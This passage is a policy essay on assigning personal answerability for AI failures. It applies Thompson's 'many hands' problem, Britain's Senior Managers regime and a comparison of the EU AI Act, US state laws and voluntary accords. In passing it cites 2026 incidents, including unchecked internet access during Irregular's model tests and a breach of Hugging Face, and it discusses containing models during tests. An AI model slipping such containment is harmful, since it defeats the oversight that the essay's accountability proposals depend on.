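The older cases only loosely fit the idea that groups escape identification and single firms escape punishment. Everyone knew who the tobacco companies were, while Standard Oil, a single firm, concealed itself. The difficulty of identifying who was responsible mattered most in the 2008 financial crisis, where it protected individuals much more than companies. The East India Company does fit the idea that single firms escape punishment, since Parliament knew for decades what it was dealing with and did little until the company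 needed money or lost control.

Rivals and defectors helped in several cases. MCI gave evidence against AT&T, and Liggett handed over the tobacco companies' papers. The East India Company, which lasted the longest, had no British rival in Bengal that could do either. But its critics also had to wait months for letters from Calcutta, and one eighteenth-century company is a poor basis for a rule.

The durations and harms aren't directly comparable either. AT&T's nine years start with a lawsuit, though the company had by then dominated American telephones for most of the century, and the tobacco companies' 45 years start with a meeting. Cigarettes killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, while AT&T mainly overcharged people and kept out competitors. Eight cases like these can show that something is possible, such as breaking up a company the armed forces depend on, but not how often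 it happens.

These cases were also chosen because they were well known, and most are well known because the companies eventually faced consequences. Suppose ten dominant firms abuse their power, and governments catch four after an average of 20 years and never catch the other six. A history of the four would report an average delay of 20 years and omit the worst failures of accountability, the six firms that were never caught. Groups can escape notice too, but a single firm that had silenced all its critics would be especially unlikely to appear in such a history.

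The 2026 incidents give some idea of how much could be missing. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but neither Services Australia nor the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. We know about the unnoticed breaches because the developers searched their own records and told someone.

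## How answerability can be assigned in advance

When Irregular tested models for several developers, nobody seems to have decided who would check that the internet connection was off. A rule could have settled this beforehand by making each company name the person responsible for the check. This is the main reply to the claim that nobody can be held to account when several organisations share power, because it is much easier to find the responsible person after a failure if companies had to name them in advance.

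### Making someone answer for the structure

Thompson would make people answer for how an organisation is set up as well as for what they do in it. Many disasters come from a faulty structure, but trying to identify who designed it tends to raise the problem of many hands again. The structure may be the result of hundreds of decisions over decades, and the people who noticed the fault may have had no power to fix it. Once investigators have separated individual mistakes from structural faults, Thompson would therefore give specific people the job of watching the structure and changing it, or recommending changes. If the same fault causes another disaster, we know who should have dealt with it, however many others contributed.

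These overseers need independence and knowledge, which correspond to the two excuses Thompson allows individuals, compulsion and ignorance. Independence and knowledge conflict because the people who know most about an organisation have usually worked there for years and still have friends inside.

Before the 2010 spill, the American agency that regulated oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico was also responsible for encouraging it. Some of the agency's officials were dishonest, but Thompson thinks encouraging drilling would probably have overshadowed regulating it even if they had all been honest. The government later split the agency into three. A ministry that both promotes and polices its country's AI industry would have the same conflict.

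Thompson's most useful example for AI concerns the credit-rating agencies, which banks chose and paid to rate their securities. In 2010 the US Senate adopted a plan for an independent board to choose the agency for each new security. The bank would still have paid, whatever the rating. Congress dropped the plan from the final law, but the same arrangement would suit AI testing. If a board assigned evaluators to developers, an evaluator that publicised a serious fault wouldn't risk losing its customer.

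### Britain's experiment with named bankers

Britain has tried naming responsible people in advance on a large scale. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", a line quoted in the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The regime began in March 2016 for banks and now covers most financial firms. The PRA, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

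Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities. The firm also keeps a map of who manages what. It must assign every duty on a set list, which includes the approach to outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers, to a senior manager. Below this level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

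Under the part of the Financial Services and Markets Act headed *Misconduct* (2020), the FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, she was responsible at the time for managing the activity concerned, and she didn't take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Under this "duty of responsibility", being named doesn't by itself make a manager guilty of whatever goes wrong. She also can't easily plead ignorance, since finding out what is going on will often be one of the reasonable steps.

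The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but it dropped the idea before the regime started, according to Yonge, Howse and Harding in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* confirms that the regulators must prove that the manager fell short. That can be difficult. In a case under earlier rules, a tribunal agreed there were failings at the bank UBS but found that the manager, John Pottage, had acted reasonably, as CMS's *Investigations and enforcement* recounts.

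Regulators have punished very few senior managers. By October 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving them, and 21 were still open. It had fined one person and was defending a decision against another, according to the FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2020). The person fined was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who was punished for his own attempt to identify a whistleblower, not for failing to control what others did.

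The consultancy Bovill later found, through a request, that there had been 64 investigations and still only one enforcement action (Financial Reporter, *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*). The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024 (McNulty, *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*). By May 2026 there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility (Mondaq, *The King’s Speech*). The few successful cases relied on other rules about personal conduct.

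There are roughly 80,000 senior managers. If regulators had punished ten of them over the regime's first decade, a manager's average chance of being punished would have been 1 in 80,000 a year, and the expected cost of a £1 million fine would have been about £12 a year. The chance is much higher for someone who breaks the rules, but if the other managers' conduct improved, fear of a fine can't explain much of the improvement.

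There seems to have been some improvement. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, though people may be reluctant to tell their own regulator that its rules don't work. An industry body's survey of bank employees is more convincing. The share who thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is still modest evidence, because the group surveyed changed between those years and there was no comparison with an industry without such a regime.

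The regime probably helps mostly because supervisors know whom to ask. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account, and supervisors increasingly wrote to firms asking for the name of the manager who would deal with a particular risk. In Bovens's terms, the regime identifies the actor and obliges her to explain herself, but it seldom leads to formal penalties. Firms cut managers' pay after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had made such cuts more common.

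For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry and found them divided over whether the lack of penalties was a failure. Some said firms now recorded their decisions more clearly. Others complained that managers called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. In AI, more caution before a release might be welcome, but an executive who fears personal blame may also prefer not to look for incidents.

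Firms may be shielding their leaders too. They reported more than 15,000 breaches of the conduct rules between 2022 and 2024, and only 96 concerned senior managers. If those rules cover about a million people, senior managers make up 8% of them but account for 0.6% of the reports. Senior managers may behave better than their staff, or fewer people may be willing to report their boss.

Britain is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability "robust". The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing annual certification and letting firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. The regulators accept that lighter rules may add some risk, according to The National Law Review's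 *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026), but the duty of responsibility would stay.

Under one proposed change, firms would still have to keep their maps and statements up to date but would no longer have to send revised versions to the regulators, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). This could matter because a firm can't quietly rewrite a document that its regulator already holds. If the regulator sees a revised map only after a failure, it has less reason to believe that the person named in it knew at the time that the job was hers.

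### What would carry over to AI

The regime already covers some firms that deploy AI. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) notes that the FCA is interested in how senior managers can meet their responsibilities when their firms use AI. If a bank's AI tool wrongly refuses loans, the regulator can look up who manages lending. The benefits office could likewise name an official who answers for its own tool's error rate.

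A developer could name one executive to decide on releases, another to keep models contained during tests, and a third to inform the victims of incidents. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government would then have known whom to ask about the four weeks in which OpenAI knew of the breach and didn't tell the government. An evaluator could have someone sign a statement of what it had not tested. A cloud company could name a person to handle signs of misuse on its servers. The duty to manage outsourcing would have been particularly useful in Irregular's case, because someone at each developer would have had to answer for a contractor's tests.

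This wouldn't remove the gaps between companies. Each map covers only one company, so two managers can each believe that the other has checked the connection between their companies. The contract between the companies would need to assign that check too. Even with a clear map, some failures can't be attributed to one person. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* discusses the case of Hunter, a former bank chief executive who had at times also been in charge of risk and finance. It comments that responsibility for weak controls is unlikely to rest with a single senior manager.

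The regime also relies on power that few governments have over AI developers, which can appoint whomever they like if they need no licence. A bank can't operate without authorisation, so its regulators can refuse a candidate or ban someone from the industry. In the year to September 2020, firms withdrew 98 of 1,360 applications to the PRA, which had never formally rejected one. Firms presumably withdrew some of these because they expected a refusal.

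The standard of reasonable steps is also easier to apply when an executive can be compared with her counterparts at rival firms. With a single firm, "a person in her position" would mean only the executive herself, and her own habits might become the standard. Similarly, if five developers all skipped the same precaution, their shared practice could become the standard.

### Whom the AI rules name

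Existing AI rules mostly assign duties to companies. The EU's AI Act goes furthest in dividing these duties among the contributors to one system. It distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. The table compares its rules with two American state laws and two voluntary arrangements.

| Rule | Who answers | For what | Who judges | What can follow |
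|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model provider | The developer | Documentation, plus testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or a restriction or recall |
| EU AI Act: system provider | The company selling a high-risk system | Data quality, risk controls and records | National authorities | Similar fines, or withdrawal of the system |
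| EU AI Act: deployer | The organisation using that system | Human oversight and monitoring | National authorities | Similar fines, though each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, and serious incidents within 15 days | The attorney general, through the courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
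| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general, through the courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Internal controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's own board | No legal penalty under the accord |
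| Embedded evaluators | A developer that admits them | Whatever it lets them see | The evaluators | Criticism, if they are free to publish it |

In the benefits case, the AI Act would require several steps that the contributors could have taken but didn't. The developer would have to tell the software company about its model's limits, the software company would have to examine its data for bias, and the office would have to give trained staff the authority to overrule the tool. Each could still blame the others, but an investigator would have a list of what each was required to do. Evaluators hired by developers have few duties under the Act, so they could more easily avoid being held to account.

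The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, including decisions about benefits, won't apply until December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July. So the Commission can already act against a model's developer, while the companies and offices closer to the harm have more time to comply.

A developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million in fines, but no more than $1 million for a violation in California. The state laws may still be valuable, because they make developers report incidents that others might not notice. An attorney general can then bring a larger case under other laws.

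These fines apply to companies. The closest AI equivalent to the bankers' map is in the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define which managers and board members are responsible for the most serious risks. But the Commission can't use the code to fine or ban any of those people.

The White House Accord is weaker still. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so the company at least has to explain itself to somebody. But a board committee is part of the company, and an auditor that the company pays has much the same conflict of interest as a credit-rating agency. The accord could have some indirect legal effect, because a company that publicly signed it and then ignored it might be accused of misleading the public, the main complaint in the states'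 suits against OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic admitted and OpenAI promised to admit, meet Thompson's requirement of knowledge much better. They can see how a company makes its decisions, including those made in the weeks before an incident. OpenAI left such decisions out of METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff may come to share the staff's views, and a developer that admitted them voluntarily can ask them to leave. The arrangement would be much stronger if a law guaranteed their access, a body other than the developer chose them, and they had to report serious faults to a regulator.

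### Several overseers with separate powers

It may be safer to have several overseers than one that a company could win over. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) develops this idea into a plan for *polycentric* governance, in which several centres of authority check one another, some of them at different levels as in a federation. It treats the most powerful AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It then examines how each of the four can limit the others' power, whether it comes from money, knowledge, storytelling, official authority or physical force.

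Calling an AI system an actor could give companies one more thing to blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say they mean only that such systems function as actors, and don't claim that they are persons. But an AI system can't pay damages or lose its job, so any check on it has to end with a person or organisation that can.

The case for separate powers doesn't depend on that idea. If incident reports go to one body, audits to another and claims for damages to the courts, a company has to win over all three. The separate state suits against OpenAI already give some protection of this kind. Thompson adds that experts tend to see the world as the industry does, so he would set up a citizens' council to challenge them, like the one set up in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

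Having several overseers could repeat the problem of many hands among them. Several agencies shared responsibility for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and none had authority over the whole, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster. Suppose an overseer who knows nobody else will check catches a dangerous fault 80% of the time. If there are two overseers, and each is less careful because the other is also checking, each might catch it only 50% of the time. Together they would catch it 75% of the time. Two overseers do better than one only if each still catches the fault more than about 55% of the time.

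Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves give this objection some support when they complain that today's AI rules are scattered across privacy, product safety, competition and other fields, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. More centres of authority won't help unless somebody gives each a definite job.

Thompson answers that the role of the extra people matters, because an overseer with no other task and a precisely defined duty is easier to blame than an official for whom oversight is one of many duties. He would make the overseers equal in rank, with rules for consulting one another and for deciding whose view prevails in a conflict. He is wary of putting another overseer above them, because that overseer would also need overseeing, and so on without end.

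This seems right but incomplete. It took a long time for anyone to confirm that the incidents in Irregular's tests had one cause, which suggests that one job is still unassigned. A single body could be required to receive every developer's incident reports and look for common causes. Other overseers could do everything else, but if that body missed a pattern in its own files, it would clearly be responsible.

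### What naming someone cannot mend

A named manager can be responsible for planning for a supplier's failure, but she can't create a second supplier. If all five developers depend on TSMC, they could all run out of chips at once, even if an executive at each had carefully documented the risk. Britain has gone further in finance, where since January 2025 it has been able to put suppliers that many financial firms depend on, such as cloud companies, directly under the financial regulators. The regulators can then question someone at the supplier, but firms still don't have another supplier to turn to if it fails.

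Answerability is also harder to assign across borders. Australia can name the official who runs its Medicare portal, but the OpenAI manager who decides when to report a breach works in another country. The AI Act makes foreign providers of most models appoint a representative in the EU, who can receive questions and documents but may have no say over the model. Even in banking, the PRA accepts that foreign law can stop a firm from getting a reference for someone it wants to hire from abroad. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their plan to liberal democracies with market economies, so it doesn't apply to Chinese developers.

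Personal accountability helps somewhat when a state depends on the firm it should punish. Banning a model might stop a tax office from working, whereas banning the executive who released it carelessly wouldn't. This may be the best reason to apply something like the bankers' regime to a single firm, where everyone already knows which company to blame. But replacing the executive wouldn't make a dangerous model safe, and the firm could threaten to withdraw its help if the government pursued its leaders. Britain is loosening its rules for bankers to help the industry grow, even though it has many banks to choose from. A government with only one AI supplier would be under much more pressure to loosen its rules.
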